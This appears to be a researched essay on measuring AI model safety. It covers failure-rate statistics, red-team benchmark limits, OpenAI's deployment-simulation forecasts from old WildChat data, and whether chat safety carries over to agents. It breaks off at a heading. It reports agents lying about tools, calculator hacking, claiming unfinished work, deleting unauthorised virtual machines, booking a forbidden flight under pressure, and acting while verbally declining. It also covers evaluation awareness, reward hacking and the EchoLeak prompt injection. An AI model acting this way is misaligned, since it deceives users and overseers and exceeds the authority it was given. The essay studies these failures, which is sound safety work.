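Yu and colleagues propose a version of the same calculation for individual types of harm, which multiplies the share of test requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests involving self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity. Requests involving hate or toxicity were also nearly three times as common in WildChat, so the estimates are about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 for hate or toxicity.

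These two figures are rough because the calculation counts every response that isn't a refusal as a failure and assumes that the benchmark's requests are as hard to handle well as the ones WildChat users typed. WildChat's shares are also old, so the figures could be wrong for today's users even if both of the model's failure rates are correct.

Reweighting the test with newer usage shares would help, but it assumes that next month's traffic will be similar to last month's. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that a record of past conversations can't by itself establish what users will type next, since this depends partly on the model's responses and the design of the product.

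### What a clean result rules out

If failures are as rare as in the first example, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 96% chance of finding none. Reweighting the prompts would then leave the measured failure rate at zero, because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. But it would change which true failure rates the test can rule out.

If a model fails at a rate p on some kind of prompt, and the prompts are independent, the chance of n responses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n responses without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

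For 1,000 clean prompts, the limit is 0.3%. For the 50 agent prompts alone, it is about 6%, or 6,000 failures per 100,000. That is 150 times the invented agent failure rate of 40 per 100,000. Testers would need about 7,500 clean agent prompts to rule out a failure rate above 40 per 100,000.

The change in use also raises the upper bound on the overall failure rate. The 1,000 clean prompts rule out an overall rate above about 0.3% with the old mix, but only above about 2.4% with the new one, because each agent prompt now represents eight times as much of the traffic.

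*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug safety researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, and that they also apply it to subgroups of patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from its finding none.

*Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on testing agents, lists failures that don't show in the final answer, such as claiming to have used a tool without using it, or leaving out a required step. A grader that reads only the agent's last message could pass all 50 agent prompts while missing several such failures. The 3/n limit would then apply only to failures the grader can detect.

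### What red-team tests can prove

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this kind of arithmetic to red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful responses. According to Kaur, a test has to meet three conditions before anyone can draw conclusions from it about a released model:

- **Statistical sufficiency:** the test has enough prompts to tell a real difference in safety from chance.
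- **Distributional validity:** the prompts represent what the model will receive in deployment.
- **Structural generalization:** a model that passes would also handle harmful requests phrased in other ways, so it hasn't merely learned to refuse particular wordings.

Kaur defends benchmarks on sample size against critics who consider them nearly worthless. AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model's true failure rate on such requests were 1%, it would have a 0.5% chance of passing all 520, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of a clean result would be 59%. A benchmark of this size is therefore useful for detecting common failures but provides little information about rare ones.

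These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but test writers often produce many variations on one template. Kaur uses a standard correction for this. If prompts come in groups of ten and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the sample counts as a little over half its size. Fifty agent prompts written from five templates would then count as about 26, and as a rough guide, a test with no failures would rule out only failure rates above about 11%.

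Published results can also omit the data needed to estimate how often users would see a failure. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 says that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur points out that the failure rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience, can't be calculated from the published numbers.

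Adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't make a test representative. Kaur argues this from an extreme case, in which a model fails at only one kind of request, which hardly ever appears in the test but makes up nearly all of deployment. The model could give a million clean responses in the test and still fail most of its users. A clean result on old uses therefore puts no limit on the failure rate in new ones, unless there is a separate reason to expect the model to behave similarly in both. There often is such a reason, but it has to come from outside the test.

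Kaur also measured how closely the prompts in AdvBench and 400 prompts from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, resemble real ones. The real prompts were the opening messages of 9,089 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kaur converted each prompt into two lists of numbers, one based on its words and one on its meaning as measured with a small language model, and compared the lists. By both methods, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real ones, with scores of 0.18 and 0.19 against 0.057 and 0.055.

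This is weaker evidence than it might seem, because prompts on any narrow subject, such as tax, would resemble each other more than they resemble a random sample of chat. By two other measures in the same paper, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real prompts. Similar prompts can also get very different responses, so the comparison can't show how wrong a forecast based on AdvBench would be.

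The "deployment" data in the comparison is also out of date, because the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations are from 2023, more than a year before OpenAI released Codex. The comparison suggests that AdvBench and HarmBench don't represent what people typed into chatbots in 2023, but it can't show how much the two benchmarks differ from the requests that a coding agent or a company's email software sends now.

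### Do attack tests need to resemble ordinary use?

Many testers would reply that AdvBench was designed to find out what a model does when someone is trying to make it misbehave, not to resemble ordinary use. An attacker doesn't pick prompts at random. A random sample of ordinary conversations can also miss the worst failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million. But an attacker who finds the right wording might be able to trigger it whenever they like.

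OpenAI says in its GPT-6 Astra report that error rates on its challenging prompts "are not representative of average production traffic", and it gives a similar warning about its tests for users under 18.

The reply holds for some claims. If a red team finds one reproducible way to get a model to explain how to make a weapon, the model can be dangerous in that way, however few users would ever ask. The reply also holds for the claim that a new model resists a particular set of attacks better than the old one did, because both models faced the same prompts.

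Testing a model with attacks doesn't show how often users will see a failure. If 1% of attacks succeed, the failure rate in ordinary use could be far lower, or it could be higher if the model has an everyday fault that the attacks don't test for. For many kinds of content, the everyday rate is arguably the one that matters. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of an earlier OpenAI safety report, the blogger thezvi cares little whether someone can trick a model into hateful statements, as long as it rarely produces them in practice.

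The reply also doesn't support a claim that a model is safe even in the worst case. A test can support that claim only if its prompts come close to the worst case, which changes as people use models differently. For example, one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5 in early 2025 used toxic conversations from WildChat. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* explains that, for each category of forbidden content, the testers took the 200 conversations whose last user message scored highest on an automatic moderation system. These were real conversations chosen for being extreme, but they came from what people typed into a chatbot, mostly before agents were common.

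An attacker may not need to type anything to an agent. In a prompt injection, they hide instructions in an email or web page that the model will read while working for someone else. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, point out that the same attack might make a chatbot produce misleading text but make an agent run code or leak data. They cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft has since fixed. It could have let a specially written email expose a company's sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. A safety test made up of harmful requests typed by a user wouldn't have revealed this flaw, however extreme the requests were.

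Developers' own tests may be less out of date than the public ones. The contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for whether the model accidentally destroys data and whether it asks the user for confirmation while operating a computer, and separates challenging prompts from representative ones. The people in industry whom Li and colleagues interviewed said they relied on internal tests, which they update with red-teaming, user logs and feedback, and didn't use published benchmarks to evaluate their products. Outsiders usually can't examine those internal tests, and the benchmarks they can run themselves often haven't been updated.

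## How well does old chat data predict the failures of a new model?

To measure how much error outdated prompts add to a forecast, researchers need to know how often a released model fails, and usually only its developer can count that. In June 2026, OpenAI published such counts for several of its models, and a method for predicting them called deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues, who developed the method, also tried it on WildChat, the public chat log from 2023 and 2024, so their results allow a direct comparison between old and recent prompts.

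### Replaying conversations

Suppose that in January a ChatGPT user asks GPT-5.2 for a dinner menu for twelve people, gets one, and then asks what the ingredients will cost per person. OpenAI can remove GPT-5.2's answer about the cost and have an unreleased model answer instead. The conversation up to and including the cost question is a prefix, which is a recorded conversation cut off after a user message.

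Deployment simulation does this with a large random sample:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from the current model's recent traffic and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next response, in a set-up as close to the real product as they can manage.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The researchers fix the grader's instructions for each fault, and the grader counts how often the fault appears. They freeze this rate as the forecast.
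5. After the release, the same grader reads a sample of the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

In the dinner example, the grader might check whether the new model claims to have looked up prices when it hasn't. Because the new model writes only one response per conversation, the simulation can't show how users would react to that response. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

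Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They replayed each model's traffic with the next model and forecast 20 kinds of fault each time, for 60 forecasts in all.

The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered a forecast on March 6, before the release. They then improved their software and registered a new forecast on April 20, after the release but a day before they first looked at the real failure rates.

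### How good are forecasts from recent traffic?

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5×. If a fault's true rate is 10 in every 100,000 responses, a 1.5× error means a forecast of 15 or about 7. Some forecasts were much worse, as these examples from GPT-5.4 show.

| Fault, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× |
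| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

In calculator hacking, the model does a sum with its web browser tool while behaving as though it had searched for something.

The simulation correctly predicted whether a forbidden kind of content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's hand-picked Challenging Prompts did so in 7 of 13. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all conventional tests.

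A much simpler forecast, which assumes that every fault will be as common in the new model as in the last one, did about as well overall as the simulation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Based on the published rates, both had a median error of about 1.5×.

The simulation was more useful when fault rates changed. For eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, it came closer than the crude forecast. It correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common, which the crude forecast by definition couldn't do. The crude forecast also can't predict a new kind of fault. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in hindsight that their audit would have caught it before the release.

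An average error somewhat below 2× is therefore unimpressive for a developer that already knows its last model's failure rates. Outsiders usually don't know those rates, so they could learn something new from even a rough forecast.

### What happened with WildChat

Williams and colleagues tested old data by taking 100,000 random WildChat conversations, two to three years old, and having GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last response. They compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average of 2.44×, against 1.75× for forecasts from recent traffic. For a fault with a true rate of 20 per 100,000, an error of 2.44× would mean a forecast of about 8 or 49, and an error of 1.75× would mean about 11 or 35.

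This loss is surprisingly small, given how much ChatGPT use changed in between. WildChat's conversations were also short, and 3% of those in a similar sample consisted only of a greeting. The loss may be small because many faults depend more on the model's general tendencies than on the subject. A model that presents guesses as facts will probably do so with questions from both 2023 and 2026.

Calculator hacking fits this explanation. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post to the paper, reports that GPT-5.1 showed the fault about as often on WildChat prompts as it had in real use. Old conversations can evidently reveal a fault that didn't exist when those conversations took place.

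Chance also causes some of the error in forecasts from either source. A fault with a true rate of 5 per 100,000 should appear about five times in 100,000 responses. But even if the prompts matched current use perfectly, the fault would have roughly a one in six chance of appearing at most twice or at least ten times, which would put the forecast off by 2× or more. Five of the 20 faults in GPT-5.4 had rates below 10 per 100,000.

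WildChat was less useful for choosing between models. It correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The nearest published figure for recent traffic is 74%, from predictions that got the direction of change right in 20 of 27 cases. Those cases covered nine kinds of forbidden content and included changes of any size.

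A forecast can be wrong about two models' failure rates and still rank them correctly. If WildChat always gave half the true rate, for example, the ranking would be perfect. The 63.9% therefore suggests that WildChat's errors vary considerably between models, or that the models' true rates are often too close to distinguish with a sample of this size.

Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's grader reads when judging misaligned behaviour such as lying about tools. When the grader didn't have the reasoning, the average WildChat error for these faults rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

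### Why the companion post reports larger errors

Sheahan and Carroll, who also worked on the paper, give higher figures for the same misaligned behaviours, 3.6× with the model's reasoning and 4.0× without it. They replayed WildChat with five models instead of three, adding GPT-5 and o3, an older reasoning model. In a footnote, they say some numbers may differ slightly from the paper's for this reason.

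The difference between 2.5× and 3.6× is more than slight. If adding o3 and GPT-5 were the only cause, their average error would have to be between 5× and 6×. They are the oldest of the five models, so they are the closest in time to WildChat. If the age of the prompts were the main problem, the forecasts for them should be better than those for the other three.

The list of faults also changed, which weakens this inference. The paper has 20 categories and the post has 19, because Sheahan and Carroll left out evaluation awareness and sexual content involving minors, and added biological risk. Of these changes, only the removal of evaluation awareness affects the average for misaligned behaviour.

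In the same post, 95% of the forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the true rate, a factor of about 11. For a fault with a true rate of 20 per 100,000, that range runs from about 2 to 220 per 100,000. Since the faults' rates spanned four orders of magnitude, the WildChat forecasts could still separate common faults from rare ones.

For each fault, Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models twice, by the fault's rate on WildChat and by its rate in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This agrees with the 63.9% in the paper. WildChat data helps predict which model is better, but not well enough to settle a close comparison.

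### Where the old conversations failed

WildChat did worst on six faults that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents:

- claiming to have completed work that the model hasn't done
- promising to work in the background
- presenting invented facts as true
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealing uncertainty

According to the post, the "raw multiplicative errors" for agent-related faults were about 37× larger than for the other faults. The post's other figures show that a typical forecast for an agent-related fault was off by less than 37×.

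The 3.6× average covers eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including these six faults. No forecast can have an error below 1×, so if the six had errors 37 times as large as the rest on the same scale, they would average at least 37×. The average for all eight would then be at least 15×, even if the other two forecasts were perfect.

The post gives no formula for the 37× figure, and the paper doesn't report it. It most likely compares plain averages, which a few enormous errors can dominate, while the other figures are geometric means. The geometric mean of n errors is the nth root of their product, and it gives extreme values much less weight.

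Forecasting six faults for each of five models gives 30 forecasts. Suppose 29 of them are off by a factor of 3 and one is off by a factor of 2,000. The arithmetic mean of these errors is about 70×, but the geometric mean is only 3.7×. An error of 2,000× might arise if a fault were fairly common in ChatGPT but hardly ever appeared in answers to WildChat prompts.

The paper's published rates support this explanation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts from recent traffic, the geometric mean of the errors is 1.75×, the same as the paper's average across models. The plain average is 2.6×, mostly because of calculator hacking.

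WildChat is probably worse at forecasting these six faults, whatever the formula. Sheahan and Carroll also used a statistical score that allows for the small number of failures in rare categories, and found significantly larger errors for the six. The size of the difference remains unclear, so 37× is not a reliable figure for correcting a forecast.

It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from the age of the conversations, because forecasts from recent traffic were poor for two of the six faults too. They were off by 21× for GPT-5.4's calculator hacking and by 2.5× for its invented facts. For the other four faults they were off by less than 1.5×, so recent prompts can predict at least some agent-related faults well.

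The label "agent-related" is also loose, since a chatbot can invent a fact or hide its uncertainty without using any tools. The true rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, which handles far fewer agent tasks than Codex, so the results don't show how well WildChat would forecast failures in a coding agent, though it would probably do worse.

### How much of the error comes from the prompts?

A forecast can be wrong because people now ask for different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. For example, a replayed model might get different search results or lack a tool that it has in ChatGPT.

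Williams and colleagues separated these two causes for GPT-5.4 by replaying it, after its release, on conversations from its own traffic. These requests matched real use, so any remaining difference from the real failure rate came from the replay environment. They also compared this replay with the original one, which used GPT-5.2's traffic. The model and environment were the same in both replays, so the difference between them came from the prefixes.

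The two effects multiply:

forecast rate / true rate = (rate on own prefixes / true rate) × (rate on old prefixes / rate on own prefixes)

A forecast can be good partly by luck, because its errors can offset each other. Suppose a fault's true rate is 20 per 100,000, and the replay gives 10 with GPT-5.4's own prefixes and 15 with the old ones. The environment halves the rate, an error of 2×, and the old prefixes raise it by 1.5×. The forecast of 15 is therefore off by only 1.33×, less than either error alone. Improving the environment could make some forecasts worse until the prefixes improve too.

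For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst of the 20 forecasts would have been off by about 2.5× instead of 21×, so the environment alone must have produced an error of at least 8× for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they sampled responses through different software from the software that serves ChatGPT users. They have since corrected this.

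Later measurements suggest that the correction helped. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own traffic and compared the results with real use. The median error was 1.2× for forbidden content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the remaining error for forbidden content, but several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

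This is good evidence that changes in use don't explain every bad forecast, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. GPT-5.2's prefixes came from December and January, and OpenAI measured GPT-5.4's real failure rates from a few days before mid-March to the end of the month. So 2.5× is the largest effect of only a few months' change in ChatGPT traffic, and two or three years of change could easily have a larger one.

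The WildChat errors come from the same two causes, since replaying an old conversation also requires an environment. The difference between 2.44× and 1.75× is probably a better indication of how much error the old prompts add than the full 2.44×.

### Old prompts or different people?

Even that difference may not be due to the data's age alone, because WildChat's users weren't typical ChatGPT users. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared WildChat's English prompts by date, type of user and region. MAUVE, a measure that gets closer to 0 the more two sets of text differ, averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, but 0.05 between prompts from different regions.

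They also tested whether such differences affect a model's performance. They trained small models on one set of WildChat prompts and answers, then compared each with a model trained on data that matched the test prompts. GPT-4o judged which gave the better answer. For example, a model trained on roughly the first four months of data lost 53% of comparisons on prompts from a few months later and tied 15%.

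Models trained on data from a different group of users, such as early adopters who rarely used the site instead of late adopters who used it heavily, lost an average of 88% of comparisons with a better-matched model. Across all kinds of mismatch, the average was 73%. These figures don't measure how much worse the models performed.

The experiment measured the quality of small models' answers, not safety, and OpenAI didn't train its models on WildChat and then test them on other data. WildChat's first release also covers only 13 months. Still, if differences between people matter as much for safety as they seem to in this experiment, a new public chat log might not give much better forecasts than WildChat unless it also came from people who use the product in typical ways.

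### Failure rates that change without a new model

A model's failure rate can change after its release. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly failure rates during the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For the median fault, the rate varied more within a deployment than from one model to the next. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between models were larger, so the biggest jumps tended to come with new models.

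Changes in what people asked for may explain part of this variation. But OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions and made other adjustments while the models were in use, and the weekly rates don't show how much each of these changes contributed.

The number being forecast can change over time. OpenAI checked its GPT-5.4 forecast against a two-week period that began a week after the release. A forecast that was accurate for those weeks could be wrong two months later.

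The variation also affects which old conversations to replay. For the GPT-5.4 forecast, the researchers sampled seven weeks of GPT-5.2's traffic because a longer period covers more kinds of use and is less sensitive to the season. They now think the most recent conversations might have worked better. This is plausible, but they haven't reported a forecast that tests it.

Changes in the measurement can also make a forecast outdated. By the time OpenAI could have checked its GPT-5.5 forecast, it had changed the simulation software too much for a fair comparison. In the GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI had already warned of drift in its traffic and software and had called the method experimental.

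For GPT-5.6, OpenAI therefore compared two simulations. It replayed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, on the same prefixes from GPT-5.5 chats. OpenAI forecast that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and that bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Any error that affects both models equally cancels out. But the comparison assumes that people will use the new model just as they used the old one, because both models get the same prompts.

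### What the experiments leave out

Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded API traffic, Codex, Enterprise accounts, employees' chats, Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT doesn't keep in a user's history) and any conversation with a file attached. The data therefore doesn't include someone asking for a summary of an uploaded contract or a programmer leaving an agent to fix a bug. This means the 1.75× and 2.44× figures come from the part of OpenAI's traffic where the way people work with the model probably changed least. Williams and colleagues also tested only the "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer.

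The models also all came from the same series and were released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after "step-changes" in what a model can do. For example, if a new model could book flights for the first time, hardly any old conversations would include a request to book one.

WildChat may also predict failures better for OpenAI's models than for others, because its users were talking to earlier OpenAI models. To check this, another developer would have to compare WildChat forecasts with its own private traffic, which Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to do.

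OpenAI says that experiments of this size can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's June 2025 traffic level, a fault just below that limit could appear up to 13,000 times a day.

Evaluation awareness may not stay low for agents or newer models either. For the GPT-6 Astra report, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' Codex tasks, using another model to simulate the tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The last figure is only roughly comparable because the original traffic came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags for misaligned behaviour than Sol, so the awareness that appeared in its reasoning doesn't seem to explain its better result.

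## Does good behaviour in chat carry over to coding and agent work?

The evidence is mixed on whether models that behave well in chat also behave well as agents. If they do, testers can keep their old chat prompts and still learn something about agents. When researchers gave a model the same harmful request in chat and with tools, it often refused in chat but took a harmful action when it had tools. But when OpenAI researchers ranked models on old WildChat prompts, the ranking almost matched the one from a test built around high-stakes scenarios.

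### The same danger in chat and in agent work

Suppose testers worry that a model will expose patients' medical records. They could write a chat prompt or an agent task, as in this invented example.

| | Chat prompt | Agent task |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Explain how to get into a hospital's patient records without permission | Send this month's trial results to an outside statistician |
| Source of the danger | The request itself | A hidden column of patients' names in the results spreadsheet |
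| Failure | Giving useful instructions | Emailing the file with the names still in it |
| Good behaviour | Declining | Removing the names, or asking about them, before sending the file |
| What the grader must check | The response | The file that the statistician received |

A model could refuse the chat prompt every time and still send the names in the agent task. The request in that task is fine, so the task tests whether the model checks what it is about to send, not whether it recognizes a bad request.

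Agents can also cause harm when the user's request is harmless. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 report, GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in agentic coding. In one replayed task, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers that exist only as software). The model couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and killed the processes running on them. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. In chat, the same mistake would have produced a wrong sentence, which the user could have corrected.

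*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that this kind of harm depends on whether an action exceeds the authority the user granted, which a model can't learn to tell from the text. The paper concludes that training can't make actions safe, and that developers should limit agents' permissions from outside the model. The argument about authority fits the deleted machines well, since the same command was allowed for one machine and not for another. But the conclusion seems too strong. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7, and training is the most likely reason.

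Agent failures can also build up over many steps. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents harmless goals that were hard or impossible to reach within the rules. In one case, a user urgently had to be in Tokyo by 9:00, but a rule forbade air travel. The agent searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, tried alternatives, and then decided to book a flight "as an exception". Without the urgency, the agent also found no permitted route, but it told the user so.

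Under high pressure, GPT-4o's average compliance with the rules fell from 71% to 55%, while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance fell from 69% to 47%. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. But a test that covered only the agent's first few steps would have missed the problem in the Tokyo case.

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents handled harmful requests more safely after doing some ordinary tasks than at the start of a conversation, so longer sessions don't always make agents less safe. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns harmless requests that turn out to be impossible without breaking the rules, rather than requests that are harmful from the outset.

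Finally, an agent's user often has to rely on the agent's own account of what it did. In chat, the answer usually is the work, so the user can judge it directly. But when an agent reports that all the tests pass, the user has to rerun them to check. Claiming that unfinished work is finished is one of the agent-related faults for which Sheahan and Carroll found WildChat forecasts least reliable. Developers seem to be making progress on this kind of honesty. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier Claude model to fail to report flawed code.

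### The same request, with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matched requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request had a chat version and a version in which the model had tools for actions such as changing a student's grade or starting a wire transfer. They ran 384 of these matched requests on each of five open models. They used fixed rules to check which tool the model called and with what details, so the model couldn't pass just by sounding careful.

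The last column of this table is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden action, if it refused in chat | Forbidden action, if it didn't refuse in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |

Refusals in chat do predict behaviour in agent work to some extent. All five models took forbidden actions less often on requests they had refused in chat than on those they had not. Llama's rate was about half as high, but Qwen's was only slightly lower.

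Chat refusals were much less useful for comparing models. Llama and Qwen refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen took forbidden actions on 54% of all harmful requests and Llama on 29%. Across the five models, the rank correlation between refusing in chat and avoiding forbidden actions is about −0.1, or practically no relation, though five models are too few for a reliable figure.

Command R looks safest partly because it rarely used its tools. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden. Improving its ability to use tools might well make it more dangerous without changing how it behaves in chat.

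The tool versions also named specific tools, so both the wording and the setting differed. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, avoided this problem by using the same requests in both settings. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent.

Pan and colleagues traced much of the difference to the rigid, code-like format that software usually uses to describe tools to a model. They measured how well the model's internal activity separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Llama scored 0.93 as a chatbot and 0.74 once the tool descriptions were added. Rewriting the descriptions as plain text raised the score to 0.89. When the researchers kept the format but replaced the words with nonsense, the score was still only 0.78. Padding the chat prompt to the length of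 the agent prompt hardly changed the score.

They then built a safeguard that first judges each request using the plain-text descriptions and passes on only the requests it considers safe. Across four models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 24% to 71%. These models could evidently recognize many of the requests as harmful, but the usual agent set-up made them less likely to refuse.

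Larger models can show a similar gap, depending on the harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of direct harmful requests without a harness. In three harnesses built for scientific work, it complied with 20%, 24% and 72%. In another, STELLA, its compliance was no higher than without a harness. A chat test of GPT-5.2 would therefore have been a good guide to its behaviour in STELLA but a very bad one for the harness where it complied with 72% of requests.

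A grader who reads only what an agent writes can miss a harmful action. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with simulated tools. All six sometimes declined a request in writing while carrying it out. For example, a model said it had to follow data protection rules but called the tools that look up and export the protected data. Even with instructions to check that each action was authorised, the models did this 219 times in roughly 5,800 runs.

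### What safety training may leave out

Pan and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate the format of tool descriptions with taking action because that format appears so often in their tool-use training. If so, safety training that consists mostly of conversations might not remove this association.

A November 2025 Anthropic paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues supports this concern. It studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and emergent misalignment, in which learning one such bad habit leads to much broader misbehaviour. Safety training on chat-like prompts produced good behaviour on chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted on agent tasks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites the result as evidence that safety training based on human ratings doesn't prevent emergent misalignment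 when a model moves from chat to agent work.

If developers train a model on the same kind of prompts that they test it on, the test mostly shows whether the training worked on those prompts. The model could then improve on the chat test while its behaviour as an agent stayed the same. This is a worse problem for testers than an ordinary gap in coverage, because the better score would make people more confident in the model.

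### How much is due to the wrapping?

An agent differs from a chatbot in the tasks it does and in its scaffold, the software around the model. Gringras changed only the scaffold. He gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, the same benchmark questions directly and through three scaffolds. The questions tested for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether the model refused the right requests. Gringras registered the plan in advance and analysed 60,112 responses.

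| Set-up | How it works | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers the question | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use simple tools | 75.1% |
| Critic | A second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first can revise it | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers | 68.6% |

The first two scaffolds made almost no difference on average. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 percentage points, but much of the drop probably came from the question format. Most questions were multiple-choice, and when map-reduce split them up, the copies of the model working on the parts usually didn't see the answer options.

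Gringras checked this by restoring the options in 200 questions. Opus answered 189 safely without a scaffold, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce and the options restored. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of the five models in this check, and none of it for the fifth, Llama 4.

The answer format also mattered even when no scaffold split up the questions. Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 220 questions. On the bias questions, models gave safe answers 94.3% of the time with options and 99.2% without them. On the sycophancy questions, they resisted the user's opinion in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of open-ended ones. Grading may explain part of these gaps, because a program checked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

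Answer format alone can change scores by 5 to 20 points, so any comparison between a chat score and an agent score needs care. If the chat test is multiple-choice and the agent test is open-ended, the scores can differ even if the model behaves the same way in both.

The averages also hide large differences between models. With map-reduce, sycophancy rose by 16.8 points in Opus and fell by 18.8 points in Llama 4 on the same questions, so an average effect of scaffolding could not have predicted both changes.

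The small effects of ReAct and the critic are some evidence that good behaviour carries over. They don't contradict the results of Gupta and colleagues, because Gringras's models were still answering chat questions. Their only tools were a calculator, a text search and a notepad, so they couldn't change a grade or delete a file. They used a tool in about a quarter of the ReAct runs for which Gringras had records. Adding software around a model may often be harmless, but giving it the ability to do damage is not.

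### What coding agents do

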